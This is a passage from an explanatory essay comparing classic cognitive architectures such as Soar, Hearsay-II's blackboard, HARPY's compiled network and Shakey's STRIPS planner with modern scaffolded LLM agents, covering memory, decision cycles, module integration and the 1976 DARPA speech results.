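# What cognitive architecture projects teach about scaffolded LLM agents

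## The parts of a cognitive architecture and of an LLM agent

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and control rules meant to support many kinds of intelligent behaviour once someone adds knowledge to it. Computer scientists and psychologists have built such systems for about half a century, partly to explain the human mind and partly to make machines that can perceive, remember, reason, learn and act without a new program for every task. Since about 2022, engineers have been doing similar work by surrounding a large language model (LLM) with memory stores, tools and control code. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. The software around it is called the scaffold, or harness. A scaffolded LLM agent is a model and its scaffold, acting in a loop toward a goal.

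Both kinds of system consist of modules, which are parts that each have their own job and a defined way of exchanging information with the rest. Getting the modules to work as one system is called integration, and people had worked on this problem for decades before LLMs existed.

### Architecture and content

Soar, which Allen Newell and two of his students began around 1980, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. The other, ACT-R, leans further toward modelling human psychology. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge. Developers have built Soar agents for robots, computer games and large simulations. These agents all run on the same architecture and behave differently because they have different knowledge.

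Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, describe behaviour as architecture times content. As the multiplication implies, an architecture without content does nothing, much as a computer does nothing without software. It therefore makes sense to judge an architecture only by how well it runs the content that someone wants to put in it. The line between architecture and content also depends on the level of description. A word processor is content for the computer that runs it, but architecture for the person writing a chapter with it.

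A perfect architecture would let an agent use all its knowledge to pursue its goals. An observer could then predict the agent's behaviour from its goals, situation and knowledge, without knowing anything about the architecture. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) point out in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that the human architecture falls short of this, and that its effects can be seen in slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

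### Newell's case for a single theory

The programme behind Soar grew out of a complaint that Newell made in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), his commentary on a set of papers by some of the best experimental psychologists of the day. In a few minutes he had written down 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from visual illusions to the way people remember the end of a list better than its middle. He added 24 either-or questions that drove the research, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He praised the experiments, but he could not see how another thirty years of similar work would produce a science of the mind, because the questions never seemed to get settled.

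Newell argued that psychologists had left out the control structure, which determines which mental operation comes next. Similarly, to know what a program can do, one needs the programming language's rules for ordering, repeating and branching as well as a list of its operations (add, take a sine, store a value). Psychologists had models of memory, but they invented a new account of control for each task. Since one person can do the same task by several methods, a critic could always explain an old result with a method nobody had considered. One remedy Newell proposed was to build a single system that would take the instructions for many different experimental tasks and carry them all out. Every assumption made for one task would then have to hold for all the others.

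Lehman and colleagues restate the argument by comparing the study of the mind to a jigsaw puzzle. Each discipline cuts its own part of the picture into pieces, which Newell called microtheories. Because a single mind produces all the behaviour, the pieces must at least be compatible, and the only way to find out whether they fit is to try to assemble them.

This argument shows that theories of memory, language and problem solving have to fit together. It does not establish the assumption behind Newell's programme that one small set of mechanisms underlies them all. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that language could have its own architecture if the mind is modular. They were betting that a minimal common set could be found. Herbert Simon, Newell's collaborator for decades, instead kept building separate programs for separate kinds of thinking and expected general principles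 to emerge from the collection.

### A small task, done with rules

Newell proposed the production system as the missing control structure. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match working memory, the small store of information the system is currently using. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reprints Newell and Simon's example of a thermostat written as production rules. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns the furnace on. If the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on, it turns the furnace off. Between 70 and 72, it stops. Below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on the electric heater.

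Even this toy example needs something beyond its rules. At 30 degrees with the furnace off, the furnace rule and the repair rule both match, and neither specifies whether only one or both should run. Arbitration means deciding which module, proposal or agent prevails when several compete, and an architecture provides a built-in mechanism for it.

A slightly richer task brings in the remaining parts. Someone asks a household assistant whether she needs a coat for her walk. The assistant here is invented, but it follows the cycle that Laird describes for Soar. Apart from working memory it has three long-term stores. Semantic memory holds facts, including the fact that the user lives in San Francisco. Episodic memory holds past experiences, including a walk last week from which she came back cold, having gone without a coat. Procedural memory holds skills, in the form of production rules:

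1. If the user asks about going out and working memory holds no city, propose retrieving her home city.
2. If the city is known and its weather is not, propose looking up the weather.
3. If the weather is known and working memory holds no similar outing, propose searching episodic memory for one.
4. If the weather and a similar outing are both known, propose answering "take a coat" and propose answering "no coat needed".
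5. If both answers are on offer and she was cold without a coat last time, prefer "take a coat".

Other rules carry out each step after the system selects it, for example by sending the city's name to a weather service.

The decision cycle is the loop in which a system takes in its situation, chooses an action and carries it out. In Soar, new information first enters working memory. All matching rules then fire in parallel, adding proposals and preferences, until no more rules match. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one action. The rules for that action then fire, and Soar sends any commands to the other modules or the world.

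On the first pass only rule 1 matches, so the assistant queries semantic memory, and "San Francisco" arrives at the start of the next cycle. The condition of rule 1 no longer holds, so its proposal disappears, and rule 2 now matches. The weather service returns 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. A third cycle fetches last week's walk. In the fourth, rule 4 puts both answers on offer, rule 5 ranks them, and the assistant recommends the coat. (Without rule 5 there would be a tie, which Soar turns into a subproblem to reason about.)

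None of these rules refers to another. The order in which they fire depends on what is in working memory at each moment, so it is easy to add knowledge without rewriting a script. The drawback is that someone has to supply all of that knowledge, and none of these five rules applies when a user asks about an umbrella.

### The same task, done with an LLM

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar task in its developer documentation, where the user just asks for the weather in San Francisco. The scaffold first builds a prompt, the text that the model takes as input. The prompt contains general instructions, a description of each available tool and the inputs it accepts, and the user's question. If the scaffold keeps notes on the user, it can add the relevant ones, which here are her home city and last week's cold walk.

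The model's output is more text. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it consists of a sentence announcing a weather check and a structured request that names the tool, get_weather, and gives the input "San Francisco, CA" in Celsius. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary code reads the request, contacts the weather service and adds the result to the conversation. The scaffold then calls the model again with the longer text. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, this next call produces the final answer, 15 degrees Celsius with partly cloudy skies. For the coat question, it would produce a recommendation.

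Coding agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The scaffold executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, so the prompt keeps growing toward the limit of the context window, the text an LLM can take into account in one call. Before the prompt reaches that limit, Codex replaces the long context with a shorter stand-in so that the agent can continue, a step called context compaction.

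The main practical difference from the older systems is that nobody wrote a rule saying that 15 degrees is coat weather for someone who feels the cold. Sumers and colleagues explain this difference by comparing LLMs to production systems. A production rule rewrites one string or situation into another. Given a text X, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible continuation Y, and a call to the model draws one of them, turning X into X followed by Y. On this view, the LLM is itself a production system, with an enormous number of implicit rules that it learned from text and that fire with some probability. No one can read these rules. A developer who dislikes the coat advice can find and edit rule 5 in the older system, whereas in the LLM agent she can change the prompt and see what happens.

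The vocabulary for these agents is still unsettled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, distinguishes the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model works from) from the harness (the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop). It also acknowledges that products such as Claude Code and Codex use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for a comparison with the older architectures, and "scaffold" works equally well as a name for it.

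### How far the parts correspond

Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a common way to describe LLM agents, and took most of its categories from Soar and related architectures. CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its decision procedure. Actions can be external, such as a call to a weather service, or internal. The internal actions are retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning over working memory, and learning, which here means writing to long-term memory.

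| Part | Cognitive architecture, as in Soar | Scaffolded LLM agent, as in CoALA | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Symbol structures that rules test and change | Data kept between model calls; the scaffold builds each prompt from it | In simple agents it is just the conversation so far |
| Semantic memory | Store of facts | Documents, databases or notes that the scaffold searches | The model's weights hold many facts too |
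| Episodic memory | Record of the agent's experiences | Logs of earlier events or runs | Many agents have none |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights, plus the scaffold's code | The weights mix skills with facts |
| Decision cycle | Propose, evaluate, select, apply | Model call, tool call, result, next call | One model call may do the proposing and the selecting |
| Learning | New rules, facts and episodes | Writing notes or code, or retraining the model | Retraining is costly, so agents seldom do it as they work |

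Procedural memory is the part that fits an LLM agent worst. CoALA classifies the weights as procedural memory because they determine what the model does with a prompt, but the same weights also store facts, such as that San Francisco evenings are cool. A developer can correct a fact in a Soar agent without changing its skills. A network's weights don't separate facts from skills, so retraining meant to improve one skill can also change other skills and facts. The weights also make it harder to distinguish architecture from content, because they both store knowledge and determine many of the choices that Soar leaves to a fixed procedure.

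Soar and Codex treat outdated information in working memory differently, which the table does not show. Soar removes a conclusion when the conditions it depended on change. In Laird's example, a robot's proposal to move forward is removed as soon as an obstacle comes within range. When a Codex user switches to another folder mid-session, Bolin explains, the scaffold leaves the old statement of the current folder in place and appends a new one, because the model can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. The agent then depends on the model to go by the later statement. Capable models will usually do so, but no mechanism guarantees it.

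Selection has moved as well. Of the five agents from 2022 and 2023 that Sumers and colleagues sorted into their scheme, only Tree of Thoughts proposed, evaluated and selected actions in separate stages. Three others (including ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with action) had the model propose one action and then took it. Newer models do much of this evaluation in reasoning text that they generate before a tool call. In the Codex sample that Bolin prints, the scaffold receives that reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, so it has no list of rejected options to check.

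The boundary between an agent and its environment is also less clear for software than for a robot. Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing it by what the agent controls. Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it without warning, while an offline copy that only the agent may edit counts as memory. By this test, the notes on the user's walks are memory only as long as nobody but the agent can edit them.

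CoALA is best taken as a vocabulary, which the paper uses to sort existing agents and point out designs that few people had tried. The paper does not build an agent along these lines and measure whether it works better.

### The size and reach of the older field

The established architectures are a small part of what people have built. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) puts the total at around three hundred. The survey covers 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, though Kotseruba and Tsotsos relaxed some of these conditions for the newest projects. They counted 49 of the 84 as active, generously including any with a publication, a website update or a code change within the previous year. They also gathered information on more than 900 practical projects that used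 these architectures.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against concluding from such numbers that the field had covered most of cognition by 2016, because an architecture is not the same as the agents built on it. Many agents show only a subset of the abilities that their architecture has in theory. Conversely, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a system for perceiving physical objects that Soar itself lacks. Publications often gave too little detail to tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from custom work for one application, so the survey credits each architecture with everything that any of its agents did. Its tables of abilities are therefore an upper bound, and there may never have been a single running system with all the abilities listed for its architecture.

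The same caution applies to LLM agents. Hugging Face notes that two products with the same underlying model can feel completely different because their harnesses are designed differently. An agent's result reflects its model and scaffold together, and crediting either one alone requires further evidence.

Whether a scaffolded LLM counts as a cognitive architecture depends on the definition used. Laird, as reported by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, excludes toolkits for building agents and requires a system to develop over time and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks. LLM agents do well on new tasks, but many change little from one session to the next. Other researchers accept only systems that model human mental processes, which would rule out nearly all LLM agents. In practice, surveys have used loose criteria, and some include a framework that its own developers do not consider a cognitive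 architecture.

AI researchers had lost interest in cognitive architectures well before LLM agents appeared. Sumers and colleagues say this was because the architectures worked only in domains that someone could describe in logical predicates and needed many hand-written rules. LLMs ease both problems because they accept almost any text and get their equivalent of rules from training.

### Connecting modules and reconciling what they hold

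The difficulty of making modules work together has little to do with either limit, and it carries over to the new systems. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) look back on their time at DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded many of the large attempts at integrated AI. They argue that an intelligent system needs standard systems integration, which connects pieces of software and hardware, but that this works at the wrong level of abstraction. The harder job is to reconcile the beliefs and intentions that different modules hold, and to coordinate their learning so that the changes each one makes to stored knowledge stay consistent. Their example is assembling a desk. Noticing that a drawer is going in upside down takes both vision and an idea of what drawers are for, and the two must be able to influence each other.

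The coat question can fail in both ways. If the weather service reports Fahrenheit and the assistant reads the number as Celsius, the connection is faulty, and a programmer can fix it by specifying the format. Suppose instead that the user flew to Denver this morning and mentioned the trip in an earlier conversation. Semantic memory still lists San Francisco as her home, episodic memory contains the trip, and the weather service answers correctly for the city it receives. She gets advice for the wrong city even though every interface works.

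Learning can make this worse. After her complaint, one process might change her home city to Denver while another adds a rule to check for recent trips. Each repair is reasonable alone, but the agent will still have the wrong home city stored after she flies back.

Goals need the same treatment as beliefs. If the assistant booked a taxi because the morning forecast predicted rain, it has made a commitment, meaning that it has explicitly adopted a plan. When the forecast improves, some part of the system has to check whether to keep the plan, which is called reconsideration. Otherwise the taxi will still come even if the passenger has already left on foot. Knowledge compilation stores the result of slow reasoning so that a system can use it at once next time (Soar's version is chunking). It can also preserve a conclusion after the beliefs behind it have changed.

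Brachman and colleagues argue from long experience of running research programmes, and they offer no measured comparison between projects that reconciled their modules' knowledge and projects that only connected them. LLMs have made it easy to connect modules, but only partly easier to reconcile their knowledge. Older designers who wanted modules to share results often used a blackboard, a common data store where independent modules read and post partial solutions, and they had to agree on a notation for it first. LLM agents use text as the notation, so almost any program that can produce text can join in. A model with both the home address and the flight to Denver in its prompt may well respond with a question about the conflict, but it can't detect the conflict if the scaffold retrieved only the address.

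## Hearsay-II and HARPY in the 1970s speech project

The blackboard comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built between 1973 and 1976. The same group built HARPY, which merged most of its knowledge into one large network. The two systems shared a task, a vocabulary and a grammar, so they allow an unusually close comparison between a flexible set of modules and a single compiled structure.

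DARPA funded Hearsay-II and HARPY as part of a five-year programme. In 1971 a study group that included Newell set the targets. A system had to accept connected speech (whole sentences spoken without pauses) from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. It would have a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow task. It could use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. It also had to keep semantic errors, in which it took the wrong request from a sentence, below 10 percent. A misheard word did not count if the system still got the request right. The group wanted a demonstration in 1976 and gave it "a moderate chance of success". Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, recalls that researchers had almost no experience with connected speech at the time.

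### Modules around a blackboard

Every step of listening is uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) give the example of a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has four candidates for one three-word phrase, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". With a longer sentence and a thousand-word vocabulary, a program can't examine every combination, but it can use one kind of knowledge to correct another. For example, grammar may rule out a word that fits the sound, and vice versa.

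Hearsay-II had a separate module, which its designers called a knowledge source, for each kind of knowledge. The final version had about ten. One module cut the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, and others proposed words, checked the grammar or predicted which words could come next. The modules never called one another and communicated only through the blackboard, which had separate levels for segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases.

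The modules wrote hypotheses on the blackboard. Each hypothesis was a guess about one stretch of the recording, for example that the speaker said "Feldman" there. It had a level, a start and end time, a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and links to the hypotheses that supported it. Rival guesses about the same stretch could stay on the blackboard together, so the system didn't have to undo its work when the leading guess failed.

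Each module has a condition and an action, like a production rule, except that both halves can be whole programs. The system runs in a loop:

1. A module changes the blackboard, for example by adding syllables.
2. A monitor detects the change and alerts every module that has registered an interest in changes of that kind.
3. If a module's condition holds, its action joins a queue, along with a note of the hypotheses that prompted it and a rough forecast of what it will add.
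4. The scheduler computes a priority for everything in the queue and runs the item with the highest.

According to Erman and Lesser's *Hearsay-II* (1978), the queue often held more than 200 tasks, so a great deal depended on the scheduler. Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1976), in *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System*, compare its job to managing a search for oil. The manager can hire geologists, seismologists and drillers, who all cost money and sometimes make mistakes. The manager should not send a seismologist to a site where a geologist has already settled the question, and should favour people who work from good data, people who are cheap and reliable, and work that brings the whole search closer to its end. The scheduler set priorities by the same principles. It had no built-in information about particular modules, so a researcher could add or remove one without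 changing the scheduler.

### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

People used Hearsay-II to search a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues trace how it handled a 2.25-second recording of the follow-up question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

The first stages ran in a fixed order, from sound to segments to syllables to words. They put 90 words on the blackboard, but only four were right ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"). "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing. The next module strung neighbouring words together, using a table of which of the 1,011 words may follow which. This produced four starting points, or islands: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The last two were wrong.

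The system then tried to extend "are". The grammar allowed 292 words after it, and a comparison with the sound left 15. The highest-rated was "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's designers, at 85. The correct word, "any", was rated only 65. A search that always extended the highest-rated phrase would have continued with "are Reddy". Hearsay-II's more cautious scheduler turned instead to islands that looked almost as good. It made no progress with "eight". The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", and 24 of them passed the sound check. "Feigenbaum" was rated highest, at 80. Because the scheduler gave extra weight to length, the long "Feigenbaum" at 80 counted for more than the short "Reddy" at 85, and the search stayed with "Feigenbaum and Feldman" for a while.

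The system extended the phrase backwards to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" and then to "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman". The module that joins words to phrases then found that "any" also ended the phrase "are any", which was still on the blackboard from the earlier attempt. It merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. Strong evidence at the end of the sentence had made up for a poorly recognized word near the beginning.

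The system kept searching after it found a complete sentence, because the first one was not guaranteed to be the best. It tried "are Reddy cited by" and several other openings, found nothing better, and turned the first sentence into a database request.

### HARPY's single network

HARPY grew out of two earlier Carnegie-Mellon systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, already had separate modules and a blackboard. By Reddy's figures, it got 69 percent of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, stored all its knowledge in one network and searched every path through it. It got 51 percent wrong but ran five to ten times slower. In *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Lowerre set out to learn which of their design choices mattered. HARPY kept a network like Dragon's but dropped the probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and it searched only a few of the best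 paths.

HARPY used the same program as Hearsay-II to cut the sound into labelled segments, but the rest of its process was different. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words in which each path from start to finish was a sentence. It then replaced every word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes, one for each speech sound at each place where it could occur, and took 13 hours of computer time to compile. HARPY recognised a sentence by finding the path through this network that best matched the recording.

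HARPY found that path with a beam search. A toy grammar from Erman and colleagues helps explain how this works. It allows six sentences: "please help me", "please help us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then by "everything" or "something". Suppose someone says "please show us something" and a noise blurs the word "show". HARPY matched one sound segment at a time, but this invented example uses whole words for simplicity. Each word adds a penalty for how badly it fits the sound. After each word, the search drops every path whose total penalty is more than 4 above the lowest.

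| Word spoken | Paths and their total penalties | Highest total kept | Paths dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | please 1 | 5 | None |
| show (blurred) | please help 3; please show 5 | 7 | None |
| us | please help us 4; please show us 6; please help me 9; please show me 11 | 8 | Both with "me" |
| something | please show us something 7; please show us everything 13 | 11 | The one with "everything" |

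The wrong path, "please help", is ahead after the second and third words. It then ends, because the grammar allows nothing after "please help us" and there is more sound to explain. A search that kept only the leading path would have failed here. The beam is the set of paths that survive each step. The permitted gap from the best path stays the same, but the number of survivors varies. The search is fast where the sound is clear, because few paths stay close to the best, and slower where it is unclear, because more do. HARPY typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes in its network.

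### The 1976 results

The final comparison also included HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Test sentences | Task | Average number of possible next words | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | 184, from 3 men and 2 women | Document retrieval, 1,011 words | 33 | 5% | 28 |
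| Hearsay-II | 22, from 1 man | Document retrieval, 1,011 words | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124, from 3 men | Travel planning, 1,097 words | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54, from 1 man | Data retrieval, 1,000 words | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HARPY was the only system that clearly met the 1971 goals, though Hearsay-II came close. HARPY used less than a tenth of the computation the goals allowed.

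Ranking HWIM and SDC against Hearsay-II and HARPY makes little sense because their grammars allowed far more words at each point in a sentence, which makes recognition harder. Hearsay-II's error rate nearly tripled when the average number of possible next words rose from 33 to 46. HWIM was also organised much like Hearsay-II, so its 56 percent error rate is poor evidence about the effect of architecture.

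Even the direct comparison used only 22 sentences, and Hearsay-II's 9 percent error was two of them. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent would get two or more of 22 wrong about 30 percent of the time, so the gap in accuracy on this test could be luck. Reddy reports that in a larger trial, on about 100 sentences from its training data, Hearsay-II had a semantic error of 16 percent under HARPY's grammar and again 26 percent under the harder one. A system normally does better on its training data than on new sentences, so HARPY's lead in accuracy was probably real. HARPY was also clearly faster. Simple changes after the official test cut Hearsay-II's computation from 85 to 60 million instructions per second of speech, but that was still twice what HARPY needed.

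### Why HARPY came out ahead

Erman and colleagues find it hard to determine exactly why HARPY performed better, but they suggest three reasons. Searching its compiled network took so little computation that HARPY could keep following a path through several badly matching sounds, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard guesses sooner and was more likely to discard the right one. HARPY also had better rules for how sounds change at word boundaries, which Erman and colleagues call an accident of the two projects' histories, since Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Finally, HARPY's developers had debugged and tuned their system much more. They had fixed its structure earlier and each test run took less computation, while the Hearsay-II team replaced most of its modules in the last months of the programme.

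The paper reports no experiment that separates these causes, such as a run of Hearsay-II with HARPY's boundary rules, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The weaker boundary rules look like an accident, but the difference in tuning partly results from the architecture, because a system that runs three times as fast allows three times as many test runs on the same computer.

In retrospect, Reddy thought that even Hearsay-I's organisation would have been adequate for the 1971 goals, given what the group had since learned about the sounds of speech. This suggests that knowledge of speech mattered more than architecture. It is one designer's judgement, not a measurement, but he had worked on all the systems except Dragon.

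### Where opportunistic scheduling worked

Hearsay-II's designers called their approach opportunistic, meaning that at each moment the system took whichever step looked most promising, anywhere in the spoken sentence. They tested it against a version without priorities, which ran every module whose condition held and then started another round. On the same sentences, the opportunistic version had a word error rate of 29 percent, compared with 48 percent for the other. It also took less than half the processing time.

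A second experiment compared growth from islands anywhere in the sentence with a search that always began at the first word. The error rates were 33 and 53 percent. (The two experiments used different configurations, so only the figures within each pair are comparable.)

Other groups found the opposite. *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control* (Paxton, 1976) describes tests at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that tried every combination of four control choices on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to work outward from islands or in a fixed direction. According to Erman and colleagues, islands did worse than some forms of left-to-right search in both the SRI experiments and HWIM. They believe this was because both groups started from single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of words, whose ratings were much more reliable. Islands also did worse in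 Hearsay-II when it started from single words.

The same problem had spoiled the first complete version of Hearsay-II, which ran in January 1976. Processing in that version was opportunistic at every level, so a promising segment could immediately set off work on syllables, words and phrases. The designers found this "ineffective and harmful" at the lower levels, because the ratings there were too inaccurate to guide a search. Even at the word level, the system proposed only about 75 percent of the words actually spoken, and it ranked a correct word, on average, between fourth and fifth among about twenty wrong ones for the same stretch of sound. The September version therefore ran the early stages in a fixed order over the whole recording, and the scheduler could choose what to work on next only once processing reached word sequences.

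So the system could arbitrate well between modules only if they rated their own work accurately. When the ratings are poor, a scheduler that follows the highest-rated lead mostly follows errors, and a plain sweep through all the data is simpler and works better. Erman and Lesser add that even good ratings justify a complicated scheduler only if there are many alternatives or each one takes a lot of computation to check.

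### What the modules' independence cost

The scheduler added little overhead. Erman and Lesser attributed 5 to 7 percent of a run to maintaining the queue and computing priorities, and about 4 percent to monitoring the blackboard for changes. Passing detailed work through a general-purpose data store slowed the system much more. An early version of the grammar module kept its partial analyses on the blackboard. When its developers moved them into a purpose-built data structure, the module ran about a hundred times faster. The first version also needed between ten and a hundred separate module runs to verify one word, while the second did it in a single step.

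The blackboard also made it hard to judge an interpretation as a whole. Ratings and other details were attached to individual hypotheses, but a candidate sentence was a network of hypotheses across several levels. Several queued actions might serve the same candidate sentence, and the scheduler could not easily detect this or estimate what each would add.

Complete independence between modules was not worth the overhead it added. A module that can assume nothing about the others has to check that its input is still valid before it acts. In a multiprocessor simulation of an early version of Hearsay-II, each module locked the parts of the blackboard it was using, and the system did the work of only four to six processors. Without the locks, it did the work of fourteen.

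Accuracy was just as good without the locks. If one module changed a hypothesis while another was using it, the change usually triggered the second module to redo its work. Hearsay-II already needed a process for correcting errors from noisy sound and weak theories of speech, and that process also corrected many errors from bad timing.

### The case for flexible structure

Erman and colleagues accept that HARPY's structure is excellent for a task with a simple and highly constrained language, but they defend Hearsay-II for tasks that need more complex knowledge, where they expected HARPY to have difficulties. Everything in HARPY had to be encoded as a network, so adding a new kind of knowledge took ingenuity, and the network grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy also points out that HARPY relied on people keeping to its predefined grammar, while Hearsay-II was supposed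 to respond sensibly to sentences it only partly recognised.

Erman and colleagues also saw flexibility as a way to find out what works. The January version of Hearsay-II got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had replaced nearly all its modules and come close to the DARPA goals with four times the vocabulary, on the same underlying framework. This is good evidence that the blackboard made large changes easy. It doesn't show that Hearsay-II was the better system to use once the changes were over, and Erman and colleagues don't argue that it was. They write that once someone has found a satisfactory method for a task, it makes sense to compile it, and the flexibility may no longer be necessary. Hearsay-II had already gone some way in this direction, since its procedure for comparing a word with the sound was in effect a miniature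 HARPY, with one small network for each word.

Speech recognition did move on to less constrained language, which tested the forecast about HARPY. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a history of the project, continues its timeline with the maximum-likelihood approach that Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer published in 1983 and Mercer's remark two years later that "there is no data like more data". The three belonged to IBM's speech group, which had aimed from the start to recognise speech with little help from a restricted grammar or task. Their approach brought back the transition probabilities that Dragon had used and HARPY had dropped, and estimated them from large amounts of recorded speech and text. Later recognisers used neural networks for more and more of the process, and many current ones convert sound to text with a single trained network.

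Erman and colleagues were therefore right about the limits of HARPY as it stood, since nobody can write out a grammar for everything people might say. But the field got past those limits by keeping the knowledge in one searchable structure and learning most of it from data, rather than by returning to independent modules and a scheduler. That counts against their forecast for speech recognition, but it is weaker evidence against modules in general. HARPY's builders wrote its grammar and pronunciations by hand, just as Hearsay-II's designers did. The later gains came largely from learning, which is separate from whether a system keeps its knowledge in one structure or many.

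The wider claim, that blackboards suit problems for which nobody has a good method yet, never got a comparable test. By 1980 researchers had used the design to interpret images, work out protein structures and plan errands. Erman and colleagues list these applications as signs of promise, but they report no rival system that did any of the same tasks with a single compiled structure. Some developers have since revived the design for teams of LLM agents.

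## Joining perception to planning, from Shakey to Stanley

Hearsay-II searched for the best interpretation of a recording, which stayed the same during the search. A robot also has to act on its interpretation, and its surroundings can change while it is planning. Over four decades, DARPA paid for three large attempts at this problem: the laboratory robot Shakey, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and the desert races, where a Stanford car called Stanley won in 2005.

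### Shakey's layers

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey, a motorised cart named for the way it shook when it stopped. It had a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to the computers that ran its software. It could travel between rooms and push large boxes. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) note that such tasks can require quite complex planning, although people commonly think they take little intelligence.

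Brachman and colleagues divide the software into three layers. The bottom layer controlled the motors and sensors through commands such as "roll" and "tilt". The middle layer combined these into actions such as "go to" and "push", each with its own error correction. The top layer contained STRIPS, which made plans, and PLANEX, which carried them out and monitored them.

All the layers used a shared model of the world, which Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, calls the heart of the software. It began with 170 logical statements about where things were, which doors were clear and how far off the robot's estimate of its own position might be. Other routines could read and change the model, as with Hearsay-II's blackboard, but it held a single account of the world instead of the blackboard's rival guesses.

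SRI had decided at the start not to do extensive research on vision, so the team made the surroundings easy for Shakey to see. The boxes were plain red, grey or white, the floor had no visible markings, and the ceiling lights left almost no shadows. Even in this setting, Shakey used separate routines for specific visual tasks instead of trying to describe a whole scene. One checked whether a path was clear, another measured an object in the way, and a third, which ran only when the accumulated error passed a set limit, looked for a doorjamb or corner to correct the robot's estimated position.

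### A plan and an unexpected box

*Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, the SRI report by Raphael, Duda and colleagues on the year to October 1971, works through an example. Shakey starts in a room that opens onto a "mystery room", which has one door to a room with a clock and another to the computer room. The clock room and computer room also share a door. Someone types a request to block that shared door with box 2 from the clock-room side.

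STRIPS planned backwards from the goal. It had a description of each action, with the conditions the action required and the statements it would add to the model or delete from it. To block a door, the robot and a pushable box had to be in the same room, with the door still clear. Box 2 was in the clock room and Shakey was not, so STRIPS looked for an action that would put Shakey there. "Go through door" would do so, but only if Shakey was already beside an open door to that room. Working back in this way to the starting room gives five steps:

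1. Go to the door of the mystery room.
2. Go through it.
3. Go to the door of the clock room.
4. Go through it.
5. Push box 2 in front of the computer-room door.

STRIPS replaced the particular rooms, doors and box in the plan with variables and stored the result as a macro-operator for going from one room through a second into a third and blocking a door there. It could then reuse all or part of the macro-operator as a step in later plans. This is an early case of knowledge compilation.

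The experimenters then planned to put a box in front of the clock-room door without entering it in the model. The model recorded that the contents of the mystery room were unknown, so Shakey would take a picture before crossing it. One vision routine would find the path blocked, and another would measure the obstacle, name it box 3 and record that it was blocking the door. The conditions for the third step would then no longer hold, and control would return to PLANEX, which would look for another way to fill in the variables of the stored plan. It would find a route through the computer room that entered the clock room by the door Shakey was supposed to block. Shakey could go in that way and then block the door, without any new planning by STRIPS.

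The next task was to clear box 3 away. STRIPS could reuse the first four steps of the stored plan and add one to push the box aside.

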